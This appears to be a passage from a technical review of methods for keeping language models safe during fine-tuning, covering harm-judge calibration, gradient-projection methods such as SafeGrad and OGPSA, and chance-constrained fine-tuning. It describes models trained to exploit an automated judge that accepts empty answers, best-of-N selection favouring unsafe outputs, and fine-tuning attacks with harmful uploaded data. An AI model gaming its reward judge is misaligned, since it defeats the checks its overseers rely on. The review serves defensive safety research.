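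hq₁ + (1 − h)(1 − q₀)

A person who checked 200 responses for Han found that the judge caught 72% of the harmful ones, and that 81% of those it flagged were really harmful. Combined with the overall rates, these figures imply that the judge also flagged about 2% of safe responses. If those error rates stayed the same, a judged rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 11.3%, and a judged rate of 5% a true rate of about 4.2%. A model that never gave a harmful response would still fail to meet a budget of 2%, because the judge would wrongly flag some of its safe responses.

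So even if the judge's error rates are constant, its bias changes as the model becomes safer. The error rates may change too. Fiedler shows that using one model's error rates to correct another's results can reverse which model looks better. Fine-tuning produces a slightly different model at every step, so reusing error rates within a single run could cause the same problem.

Han's main comparison held up under several other checks. A stricter judge that could see the images found 20.8% harm with raw scores and 12.6% with calibrated ones, compared with the original judge's 12.7% and 7.1% on the same runs. Harm was lower with calibrated scores under both judges, but it fell below 10% only under the original judge, with which the human checker agreed more often. Calibrating on labels from Llama-3.3-70B gave 6.6% harm instead of 6.1%, averaged over three runs without the division.

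Agreement between judges is only weak evidence that they are right, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to adversarial prompts. One automated judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of the responses, four other judges did little better than chance, and they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. These responses were harder to judge than average because one judge had flagged them all, so judges should do better on ordinary responses. But a safety budget needs the average harm score to be accurate on adversarial prompts too.

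### When the model moves beyond the labelled responses

Calibration can also fail when the model starts to give responses unlike the labelled ones. Landesberg and Narayan (*Causal Judge Evaluation*, 2025) used trusted labels from GPT-5 to calibrate a judge's quality scores on one model, then applied the same calibration to other models. The calibrated scores were accurate for similar models but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. An error that large in a harm score would be about three times a budget of 0.10.

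They recommend collecting a small set of fresh labels for each new model and checking whether label minus calibrated score averages zero. In the notation above, this average is −b. A developer could run the same check at several points during training and recalibrate when it fails. Han made a similar comparison for one calibrated run after it had finished, and found that the calibrated averages stayed within 0.03 of the judged rates from step 20 onwards.

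Such a check can still miss a rare kind of response that later becomes common. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with an automated judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accepted empty answers such as a single "{". The original model gave answers from the 14 families they studied only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so a few hundred labelled responses would almost certainly have contained none.

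Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned models to give these answers more often before reinforcement learning began. In 12 of 36 runs, the model then learned to exploit the judge. This happened only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the danger depends on how often the model already produces such answers. The frequency of an answer multiplied by the judge's chance of accepting it was the best predictor of which flaw a model would exploit first. It was right in all 12 runs, while the chance of acceptance alone was right in six.

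The same could happen with a harm score that misses one type of harmful response. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that generate many answers and choose the highest-reward one that passes a safety filter. Some unsafe answers pass, and choosing by reward may favour them. Under a safety budget, the missed responses would also lower the average harm score, so the multiplier would fall while real harm rose.

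## SafeGrad and related methods: removing the part of the gradient that conflicts with safety

A Lagrange multiplier raises the penalty on harm only after the average harm score exceeds the budget, whereas gradient projection corrects each step before the weights change. Gradient projection also avoids the scorer bias described above because it needs no harm scorer during training. It needs only a small set of safety examples, though these can have gaps too.

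### How SafeGrad works

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, developed the method of that name for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. Some of that data may be harmful, by accident or on purpose. The company also has a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the task gradient g_u on a minibatch of the customer's data.
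2. Compute the safety gradient g_c on a minibatch of the trusted examples.
3. If g_u · g_c is negative, the two conflict. Replace g_u with its projection g_u′, which is at right angles to g_c. Otherwise leave it alone, so that g_u′ = g_u.
4. Move the weights by −η(g_u′ + ρg_c), where ρ is a fixed number, 1 by default.

The safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model and the new one on the trusted examples. The average is weighted by the original model's probabilities, so the loss is high when the new model gives low probability to words that were likely under the original. An ordinary refusal loss uses only the probabilities of the words in one target refusal, while the KL loss compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next words. The difference matters most when safety examples are scarce. With ten examples, the trained model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of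 test prompts with the KL loss and 31.5% with the refusal loss.

### Where the safety margin comes from

Projection alone leaves no safety margin, and the added term ρg_c supplies one. In a conflict, the projected part contributes nothing to g_c · d, and what remains is

g_c · d = −ρ‖g_c‖²

so the margin m is ρ‖g_c‖². In the two-weight example, SafeGrad's direction is (−ρ, 1). Setting ρ to 0.2 or 0.5 gives the two directions that had a safe step length.

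The margin reduces utility somewhat. The task loss falls at the rate ‖g_u′‖² − ρ|g_u · g_c|, and in the two-weight example this rate reaches zero at ρ = 1. Real conflicts seem to be much milder. The cosine (the inner product divided by both lengths) of the example's gradients is −0.71, while Yi and colleagues measured −0.05 when a quarter of the customer's data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 cut accuracy on their test task by only about one percentage point.

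At the start of training, however, there is no margin. The new model equals the original, so the KL divergence is zero, its minimum. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and the first step is ordinary fine-tuning. The safety gradient appears only once the model has moved, and then pulls it back. SafeGrad therefore can't keep the KL divergence from rising above its starting value, though a small rise doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers.

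The whole update is a weighted sum of the two gradients, g_u + (ρ + μ)g_c, where μ = |g_u · g_c|/‖g_c‖² when they conflict and 0 otherwise. The safety weight, ρ + μ, therefore increases with the conflict. If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.05, μ is 0.05, which adds little when ρ is 1. If the safety gradient is a tenth as long as the other and the cosine is the same, μ is 0.5. The main experiments don't include a run with the KL term but no projection, so it is hard to tell how much of SafeGrad's success comes from the projection.

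### Results as the share of harmful data rises

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small open chat model, on 1,000 examples of classifying film reviews by sentiment. They replaced between 5% and 25% of the examples with harmful questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, then average accuracy on the task. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data. PTST leaves out the safety instructions during training and restores them afterwards.

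| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2% |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7% |

SafeGrad's rate barely changed, and the pattern held for other models. Its average rate over the five shares was 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

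The comparison with SafeInstr isn't quite fair. Both methods had 100 safety examples, but SafeInstr mixes them with 1,000 others, so they make up about a tenth of the training signal. SafeGrad uses a fresh safety batch at every step and gives it at least the same weight as the task. SafeGrad's rate was 11.7% with 20% harmful data and the ordinary refusal loss. The heavier weighting and the projection together account for the drop from 32.7% to 11.7%, and the KL loss accounts for the rest.

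These are also attacks, whereas a developer may train only on clean data such as mathematics problems. On harmless data the average cosine was 0.02, so the projection would have little to remove and most of the protection would have to come from ρg_c. Harmless data can still make a model much less safe, and Guo and colleagues found that this happens even when they select examples with little conflict. Yi and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy, but not whether SafeGrad makes a model refuse harmless requests more often.

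### Correcting the weights instead of the gradient

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, take the task step first and repair it afterwards. If the safety loss at the new weights θ⁺ is above a threshold τ, they move the weights by

−((c(θ⁺) − τ)/‖g_c‖²) g_c

with g_c measured at θ⁺ and a cap on the size of the correction. Like the extra term in CSPO, the correction is based on the distance to the limit. They suggest setting τ to the original model's average safety loss.

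In the two-weight example, a task step of 0.1 along (1,1) raises the cost to 0.12. The correction reduces it to about 0.0097, nearly the same as the 0.01 left by projecting the gradient first. SPARD's advantage comes at the next step, when it measures how far the cost is above τ and removes the excess. This keeps errors from accumulating, whereas pure projection doesn't track the starting cost.

Its results also depended heavily on which safety examples Chen and colleagues used. When they trained on GSM8K with 10% harmful data added, attacks succeeded 68.8% of the time with safety examples unlike the training data and 11.4% of the time with fairly similar ones. The rate rose to 16.6% with nearly identical examples, probably because such a narrow set leaves out other kinds of harm.

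### One direction for safety

SafeGrad re-estimates its safety gradient from a minibatch at each step. Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) uses a small set of safety directions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, meaning that a few directions account for most of them, while task gradients spread over many more and often conflict with them. They also report that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. SPF removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. They found that it kept task performance and nearly all of the original safety, even with adversarial training data.

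*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with several of the same authors, gives evidence that one example can restore much of the safety a model loses in fine-tuning. The researchers repaired fine-tuned models by training them for ten passes on a single refusal to the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples, and with none after the repair. After GSM8K training, the repair cut the rate from 7.6% to zero and left maths accuracy at 84.9%.

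However, the researchers used an algorithm to select the example from 256 candidates rather than picking it at random. The repair also made Mistral-7B less likely to comply with harmful requests than it was originally. It complied with 23.6% of them before any fine-tuning, 29.4% after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 16.4% after the repair. The model may simply have become more reluctant to answer, but the main tests don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would help check this.

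Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, also found that gradients from harmful examples concentrate in a few directions. But those gradients were more similar to the gradient for refusing harmless prompts that look risky than to the gradient for answering them. A method that protects the refusal directions may therefore protect needless refusals too.

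Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found that directions that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour, and concluded that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limits. Safety gradients can still be low-rank, because the task may need the same few directions. If so, projecting them out protects safety but makes the model learn the task less well, and no choice of subspace fully avoids this.

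### What SPF's guarantees need

Zhang, Hu and colleagues state that SPF guarantees convergence on the task and a bound on how far safety drifts. The smoothness bound shows what such results depend on. Let Pg_u be the task gradient with its component in the safety subspace removed, and suppose training takes plain gradient steps with exact gradients. If the step size η is at most 1/L_f, where L_f bounds the curvature of the task loss, each step lowers that loss by at least (η/2)‖Pg_u‖². The loss can't fall without limit, so Pg_u must approach zero. Training then converges to a point where no permitted direction helps, and the model may do worse on the task there than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

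For safety, suppose each of T steps has length s, and the part of the safety gradient outside the subspace never has length above r. Then

c(θ_T) ≤ c(θ₀) + T(rs + (L/2)s²)

Halving the step length and doubling the number of steps halves the curvature term. The term with r doesn't change, because the total distance Ts stays the same. Small steps therefore help only if the subspace continues to contain the current safety gradient.

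In the two-weight example, suppose the model takes ten steps of length 0.03 from (0,0). If each step is at right angles to the current safety gradient, the safety loss ends at 0.009. If every step is at right angles to the starting gradient, the model ends at (0, 0.3), where the loss is 0.09, ten times as high. A single example may give a good estimate of the safety direction at the start but be a poor guide later.

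### OGPSA reverses the roles

Developers can use the same geometry to protect a model's capabilities while making it safer. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). Every few steps, the method computes one gradient on general helpfulness data and another on truthfulness data. It then removes from each safety gradient the component that lies in the plane of those two. They prove that the resulting direction improves safety fastest among all directions that leave the losses on both datasets unchanged to first order.

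That requirement is stricter than "no worse". OGPSA removes the overlap even when the safety step would have improved helpfulness, whereas SafeGrad projects only when the gradients conflict. OGPSA also has no counterpart to the ρg_c term, so it has no margin, and curvature can gradually raise the reference losses.

Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval precise instruction-following, SimpleQA accuracy on short factual questions, and MMLU knowledge of many academic subjects. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

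| Model | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| OGPSA | 94.5 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 |

Both models recovered substantially on IFEval, though Llama's safety score was somewhat lower. Mixing in 10,000 general examples instead gave a slightly higher IFEval score than OGPSA on Llama (59.2%) but a clearly lower score on Qwen (56.9%). Both models were also much less safe with this approach, with StrongReject scores of 75.7% for Llama and 73.2% for Qwen.

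The paper's summary figure, average gain, is less informative. It is the mean percentage change over ten tests, and OGPSA raised it from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen. SimpleQA alone supplies about 7.5 of those 8.8 points, because its rise from 0.5% to 3.0% is large relative to the original model's score of 3.3%. On Llama, SimpleQA contributes more than the entire improvement, so the other nine tests combined lowered the average. Sun and colleagues warn that readers should look at the individual scores.

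They also tested how often the subspace needs updating. In DPO training on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.6% without projection, 1.5% with a subspace they never updated, and 3.4% with one they updated every five steps. This matches the two-weight calculation, although IFEval showed no such clear pattern.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles in SafeGrad to protect reasoning during safety training. It uses reinforcement learning with GRPO on reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. When the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient and then adds a multiple of the reasoning gradient, which gives reasoning the kind of margin that SafeGrad gives safety. To avoid removing too much of the safety gradient, it computes the reasoning gradient from only the examples that conflict least with the safety gradient.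 This leaves more room for safety training, but the constraint no longer covers the reasoning problems that the safety step is most likely to damage.

*NeuronGuard* avoids favouring either goal by choosing at random which gradient to project. When it projects the safety gradient and leaves the task gradient unchanged, the combined step can still raise the safety cost. If the two gradients are equally long and the step is their sum, this happens once the angle between them exceeds about 128 degrees.

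### Conflict in parts of the network

All of these methods can treat the model's trainable weights as one long list. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead look at attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. For each head, they multiply two numbers. The first is (1 − cosine)/2, where the cosine is between the head's safety and utility gradients. The second is how much general ability drops when they switch the head off, relative to the effect on refusals.

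They then used 10,000 examples to train three models to be safer, updating only some of the heads. The table shows the average score on four tests of general ability, followed by the average on three safety tests.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1, 67.2 | 76.9, 57.3 | 35.5, 50.1 |
| All | 36.8, 90.6 | 49.9, 88.7 | 26.1, 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8, 94.4 | 70.5, 78.6 | 30.9, 66.1 |
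| Quarter with most conflict | 56.0, 91.8 | 54.8, 77.3 | 19.3, 70.2 |
| Quarter with least conflict | 61.3, 92.6 | 73.3, 81.5 | 32.5, 65.1 |
| All, with projection | 59.7, 89.8 | 74.1, 77.0 | 38.6, 58.9 |
| Least conflict, with projection | 64.8, 89.7 | 74.2, 80.4 | 36.5, 65.4 |

The gap between the most and least conflicting heads is large on Qwen and Mistral, which is good evidence that the location of the update matters. But training a random quarter of the heads already avoids most of the damage, and choosing the best quarter adds only two to four points of general ability. Projection across all heads also recovers most of the loss, but on Qwen and Mistral it does so partly by lowering safety, by 12 and 14 points respectively.

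It is less certain that the score measures gradient conflict. If the cosines within heads were as small as those in the SafeGrad study, the first number would range only from about 0.49 to 0.58, while the second can vary by a factor of seven, so the ranking would mostly reflect how important each head is. Cai and colleagues found that the product of the two numbers predicted the damage better than either alone, which suggests that the cosines within heads vary more than those in the SafeGrad study. They report correlations between 0.73 and 0.95 for the combined score, but each is based on only four groups of heads, so even 0.95 is barely statistically significant.

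The study covers only one set of weights in each head, the query projections, and uses a map that Cai and colleagues made before training. They acknowledge that the conflict could move elsewhere during training.

### Noisy gradients

SafeGrad's experiments used batches of ten examples, which could easily give the wrong sign when the average cosine is so close to zero. Suppose the measured cosine varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true average is −0.05, the test misses the conflict in about 16% of steps. If the true average is 0.02, as on harmless data, the test finds a conflict in about 34% of steps.

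These errors don't cancel out, because the method removes the task gradient's component along the safety gradient only when it points away from safety. If that component is pure noise with standard deviation s, what remains still averages about 0.4s in the safe direction, so noise in the task gradient can make the method more cautious than its formula suggests. Noise in the safety gradient is more dangerous, because the projected step is then at right angles to the wrong vector, and the margin has to be large enough to make up for that error.

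### What Adam does to a projected gradient

So far each step has followed the gradient exactly, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Both keep a running average of each entry of the gradient and another of its square. They divide the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with typically small gradients get relatively larger steps. *LDAdam* (2024), which proposes a low-memory alternative, points out that Adam depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Whether two directions are at right angles doesn't depend on that choice, but directions at right angles generally don't stay that way when each axis is rescaled separately.

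For a new pair of gradients, g_u = (1, −3) for the task and g_c = (1, 2) for safety, the inner product is −5, so they conflict. The projected task gradient is (2, −1). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, leaving only the signs. The table gives the steps and the first-order changes, all per unit of η.

| Update | Step | Safety cost | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, plain step | (−2, 1) | 0 | −5 |
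| Projection, then Adam | (−1, 1) | +1 | −4 |
| SafeGrad with ρ = 0.4, plain step | (−2.4, 0.2) | −2 | −3 |
| SafeGrad with ρ = 0.4, then Adam | (−1, 1) | +1 | −4 |
| SafeGrad with ρ = 1, plain step | (−3, −1) | −5 | 0 |
| SafeGrad with ρ = 1, then Adam | (−1, −1) | −3 | +2 |
| Adam, then projection | (−1.2, 0.6) | 0 | −3 |

With ρ = 0.4, SafeGrad's step has a safety margin before Adam rescales it, but raises the safety cost afterwards. With ρ = 1, the step is safe but makes the model worse at the task. The first step is an extreme case. Later, the distortion depends on how much Adam's running averages differ between weights, and in this example the projected step stays at right angles to g_c only if those averages are equal. Momentum adds another error because it mixes in earlier gradients, which SafeGrad projected against earlier safety gradients.

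Yi and colleagues describe SafeGrad with a plain gradient step but trained it with AdamW. In their plot, the cosine between the projected gradient and the safety gradient is exactly zero when the two gradients conflict before projection. But they measured this on the gradient that goes into AdamW, not on the weight update that comes out. Their low harm rates are still real, but they can't be explained by updates at right angles to the safety gradient.

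A simple fix is to project Adam's step instead of the gradient, as in the last row. This restores the first-order condition and takes only one more inner product, but it still needs an added margin for curvature and noise.

### The cost of a second gradient

Computing safety gradients takes extra time and memory. In one comparison, SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, against 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, partly because its KL loss also requires running the original model. SafeGrad with an ordinary refusal loss used 14.4. OGPSA, which computes its reference gradients only occasionally, lengthened supervised training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

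Selecting heads takes time before training starts. Cai and colleagues needed about a minute per head with 100 examples on an H800 data-centre GPU. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so mapping them all one at a time would take about 17 hours. The team also found that the pattern of conflict changes with the subject area, so a developer may need a new map for each kind of task.

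## Chance-constrained fine-tuning: limiting how many safety examples get worse

SafeGrad and the other projection methods protect the average loss over their safety examples, but an average can hide large increases on a few of them. Suppose fine-tuning raises the loss by 2 on 5% of the examples and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by only 0.1, but the safe answers in that 5% become 7.4 times less likely, and the model may have started to help with those requests. The average would also rise by 0.1 if the loss on every example rose by 0.1, but each safe answer would then be only about a tenth less likely.

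When safety is measured as an average, improvements on some examples can completely hide damage on others, as they did with Safe RLHF's average cost. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit how many safety examples may get worse.

### The constraint

Let Δᵢ be the rise in the loss on safety example i since fine-tuning began. The constraint is

(share of examples with Δᵢ > τ) ≤ α

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05. With 5,000 safety examples, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on up to 250 of them. This threshold is strict for long answers because the loss is defined as a sum over all the words. In a 100-word answer, the loss rises by more than 0.1 if each word becomes 0.1% less likely.

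Such limits are called chance constraints and date from the 1950s. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe them as a compromise for when meeting a requirement every time would cost too much or be impossible.

The constraint limits how many safety examples get worse, but not how much worse they get. The model in the opening example, with 5% of its examples worse by 2, is exactly at the limit and so satisfies the constraint. The constraint also doesn't depend on which examples get worse, so all 250 could be about weapons.

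The share of safety examples that get worse also differs from the share of answers that are harmful, because a chat model picks its words partly at random and can give a harmful answer to a prompt it usually refuses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that even rare failures will happen when people query a model billions of times a day. It estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions.

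### A smooth upper bound

Because a count has no useful gradient, Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp. Each example contributes

max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0)

where β sets the slope. This is more than 1 for every example over the threshold and never negative, so its average is at least as large as the share being limited. If the average is at most α, the chance constraint holds.

They use β = 10. Since τ is 0.1, the 1 cancels and each example contributes max(10Δᵢ, 0). The requirement becomes

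average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ ατ = 0.005

So in the experiments the method does limit an average, but improvements can't offset losses in it. RePO does the same when it counts only costs above zero. The table compares the measures in four invented cases, with a limit of 5% for each of the last two columns.

| What happens to the examples | Average change in loss | Share worse by more than 0.1 | Smooth upper bound |
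|---|---|---|---|
| 5% worse by 2, the rest unchanged | +0.1 | 5% | 100% |
| 5% worse by 2, the rest better by 0.2 | −0.09 | 5% | 100% |
| All worse by 0.01 | +0.01 | 0% | 10% |
| 1% worse by 0.4, the rest unchanged | +0.004 | 1% | 4% |

All four cases meet the chance constraint, but only the last meets the smooth version. A developer would probably want to reject the first two, since the damage is severe. The third fails only because the bound is conservative.

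With these settings, Entesari and Fazlyab's correction gives an example that is worse by 0.001 as much weight as one that is worse by 2, because the ramp has the same slope for every example that has got worse at all. So the correction doesn't emphasize examples near or above the threshold, although they write that it does.

Nemirovski and Shapiro prove that, up to scaling, no other convex function gives a tighter bound of this type than the ramp. They also show that choosing the best slope for each set of losses amounts to limiting the average of the worst cases. Here, the worst 5% of examples could get worse by at most 0.1 on average. The third case would pass this test, though just raising β from 10 to 11 would also be enough to accept it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same worst-case average in reinforcement learning and lets users choose what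 fraction of cases counts as the worst when they run the model.

Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* give a small example of how conservative the ramp can be even with the best slope. The task is to maximize revenue while meeting ten random constraints at least 90% of the time. The ramp's solution met them 96% of the time on fresh data, so it failed less than half as often as allowed. A solution based on average values earned more than twice as much but met the constraints only 3% of the time.

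### The correction from control barrier functions

The next step is to keep the smooth constraint satisfied during training. Let G(θ) be the average of the ramp minus α, so that the constraint is G(θ) ≤ 0. Engineers use control barrier functions to keep machines such as robots out of dangerous states. The idea is to limit how fast the machine may approach danger according to how much room it has left. For fine-tuning, the rule is

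∇G · d ≤ −κG

where d is the direction of the update and κ is the barrier parameter. If G is −0.05, it may rise at a rate of up to 0.05κ. If G is zero it may not rise, and if G is positive it must fall. This is the condition that Topkis and Veinott used against jamming, with κ in place of their constant M.

Among the directions that satisfy the rule, Entesari and Fazlyab choose the one closest to ordinary gradient descent:

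d = −g_u − λ∇G, with λ = max(0, (κG − g_u · ∇G)/‖∇G‖²)

When the ordinary step already satisfies the rule, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the correction is just large enough to satisfy the rule. Like CPO, the method recomputes λ at every step.

Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, had already derived this correction for general optimization problems. They prove that a path that starts within the constraint never leaves it, and show that the rule becomes plain projection as κ grows without limit. But their proof is for continuous motion, in which the direction adjusts at every instant, while training moves in steps.

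### What happens when κ is the inverse learning rate

Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1/η. With their learning rate of 0.00001, κ is 100,000. Multiplying both sides of the rule by η then gives

G(θ) + ∇G · (ηd) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the linear prediction of G after the step. The rule now requires only that this prediction meet the constraint. CPO uses the same linearized constraint with a trust region.

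This removes the gradual approach that barrier functions are meant to provide. The usual condition for a system that moves in steps, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives it, is

(slack after the step) ≥ (1 − γ)(slack before the step)

with γ between 0 and 1. To first order, γ is κη. Setting κ to 1/η makes γ equal to 1, so a single step may use up all the slack. In continuous motion with the same κ, at least 37% of the slack would remain after the same amount of time.

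Suppose the two-weight example has a cost budget of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1. With κ = 10, the direction is (0.5, 1), and the first step raises the cost to 0.0625, which is over budget. With κ = 5, the direction is (0.25, 1), and the cost rises only to about 0.036. The larger κ helps once the model is over budget, because each step is then meant to remove the whole excess. The second step with κ = 10 cuts the excess from 0.0125 to about 0.0066.

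In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) show how to guarantee that, with exact gradients, a finite step from a safe policy always leads to another safe policy. They add a term to the rule that grows with the squared length of the step, which provides a safety margin against curvature. They also require η to be below both 1/κ and 1/L, where L bounds the curvature of both the objective and the constraint. The chance-constrained method has no such term, and it sets κ to exactly 1/η, which this requirement excludes.

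Their analysis of sampling error points to the same weakness. The number of trial runs needed at each step depends on a margin that includes (1 − κη) times the current slack. If κη is 1, that term is zero, so unused slack gives no protection against a bad estimate.

Mestres and colleagues used κη values of 0.5 and 0.9 for two simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles. For the first robot, they estimated that about 99.96% of the policies during training met the limit, compared with 99.88% for CPO and 27% for a method with a multiplier that started at zero. These are small control tasks, in which the researchers could run 100 fresh trials at every step.

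### Ten examples per step

Computing G over all 5,000 safety examples at every step would be very slow for a language model, so Entesari and Fazlyab use ten at each step. A single violation is then 10% of the batch, which exceeds α = 5%. The smooth version is even stricter, because one example that gets worse by just over 0.05 (half of τ) puts the batch over the limit if the others haven't got worse.

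Suppose exactly 5% of the examples get worse by slightly more than 0.1 and the rest are unchanged. About 60% of batches will contain none of the worsened examples, so the method will make no correction. The other 40% will appear to be well over the limit. If the true share is 10%, twice what the constraint allows, 35% of batches will still contain none of them.

To allow for this noise, Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer ρ to the estimate of G:

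∇G · d ≤ −κ(G + ρ)

The method then starts correcting once the estimate comes within ρ of the limit, which in effect lowers the permitted share from α to α − ρ. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, the permitted share falls from 5% to 3%.

A buffer of this kind is of little use when a batch has only ten examples. In the 5% case above, the estimate from a batch has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is larger than the budget of 0.05. A buffer of one standard deviation would therefore require a negative share of bad examples, which is impossible. With 500 examples, the standard deviation would be about 0.01, and a buffer of 0.02 would make sense. Entesari and Fazlyab give no value for ρ in their experiments.

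The paper describes the algorithm with a plain gradient step, but its experiments used AdamW. As with SafeGrad, AdamW rescales the gradient, so even the linear approximation of the constraint may not hold.

### The comparison with seven defences

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained each model on 5,000 prompts with answers labelled safe, a stage they call alignment, to produce the reference model. They then trained the reference model for 20 passes on 1,000 examples. Half were harmful questions with harmful answers, and the other half came from one of three useful tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, or solving GSM8K maths problems. To measure harm, they gave each finished model 700 new harmful prompts and had a classifier grade the answers.

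The table below shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K. The middle columns are for training data that was 50% harmful, and the last two are for data that was 5% harmful. Safe LoRA and AsFT, explained in the next section, limit the directions in which the weights move.

| Model or method | Harm, 50% | Accuracy, 50% | Harm, 5% | Accuracy, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reference (no fine-tuning) | 35.0% | 17.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
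| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% | 47.0% | 66.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% | 41.5% | 62.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% | 35.4% | 14.7% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% | 36.7% | 15.3% |
| Chance-constrained | 36.0% | 26.7% | 38.6% | 39.5% |

When half the data was harmful, the chance-constrained model was about as harmful as the reference and better at maths than the other two models that stayed near that level. But its gain in maths accuracy was only about a fifth of the gain from plain fine-tuning, and its final accuracy of 26.7% was slightly below the 28.0% that Qwen-3.5-4B scored before alignment.

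With 5% harmful data, SafeGrad looks like the better choice for many developers. Its harm rate was about 3 percentage points higher than the chance-constrained method's, but its maths accuracy was 23 points higher. A developer with a strict limit close to the reference model's harm rate would still prefer the chance-constrained method.

The method lost little accuracy on the two classification tasks. The 4B model classified 95.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 97.3% after plain fine-tuning, and its harm rate was 34.0% instead of 54.6%. The model had little to learn from these tasks, though, since it had scored 91.5% on reviews and 100% on news before fine-tuning.

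The method had the lowest harm rate in four of the nine combinations of model and task. Safe LoRA or AsFT had the lowest in the other five, by up to 4.7 points. Entesari and Fazlyab state in the abstract that their method consistently outperforms the others. They argue that the fair comparison is accuracy among methods that keep harm near the reference level, and by that standard their method does well on GSM8K for all three models.

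### How certain the results are

The accuracy figures come from 200 test questions and three training runs. With 50% harmful data, the chance-constrained model's GSM8K accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. Its gain of 9.7 points over the reference therefore has a standard error of roughly 7 points and could be mostly luck. The gain of 22.5 points with 5% harmful data is much more reliable because the three runs differed very little.

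A separate GSM8K test makes the first gain look even weaker. When Entesari and Fazlyab replaced the barrier correction with a Lagrange multiplier, the harm rate rose from 30.3% to 38.0%, which favours the barrier method. But the barrier method's accuracy in this test was only 14.0%, no better than that of Safe LoRA and AsFT, whose low harm rates Entesari and Fazlyab attribute to a degraded model. On the other two tasks, the harm rates of the barrier method and the multiplier differed by about 2 points or less.

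All the GSM8K scores are low for models of this size, possibly because the test cut answers off after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). If so, some of the improvement after fine-tuning may come from the models learning to answer briefly.

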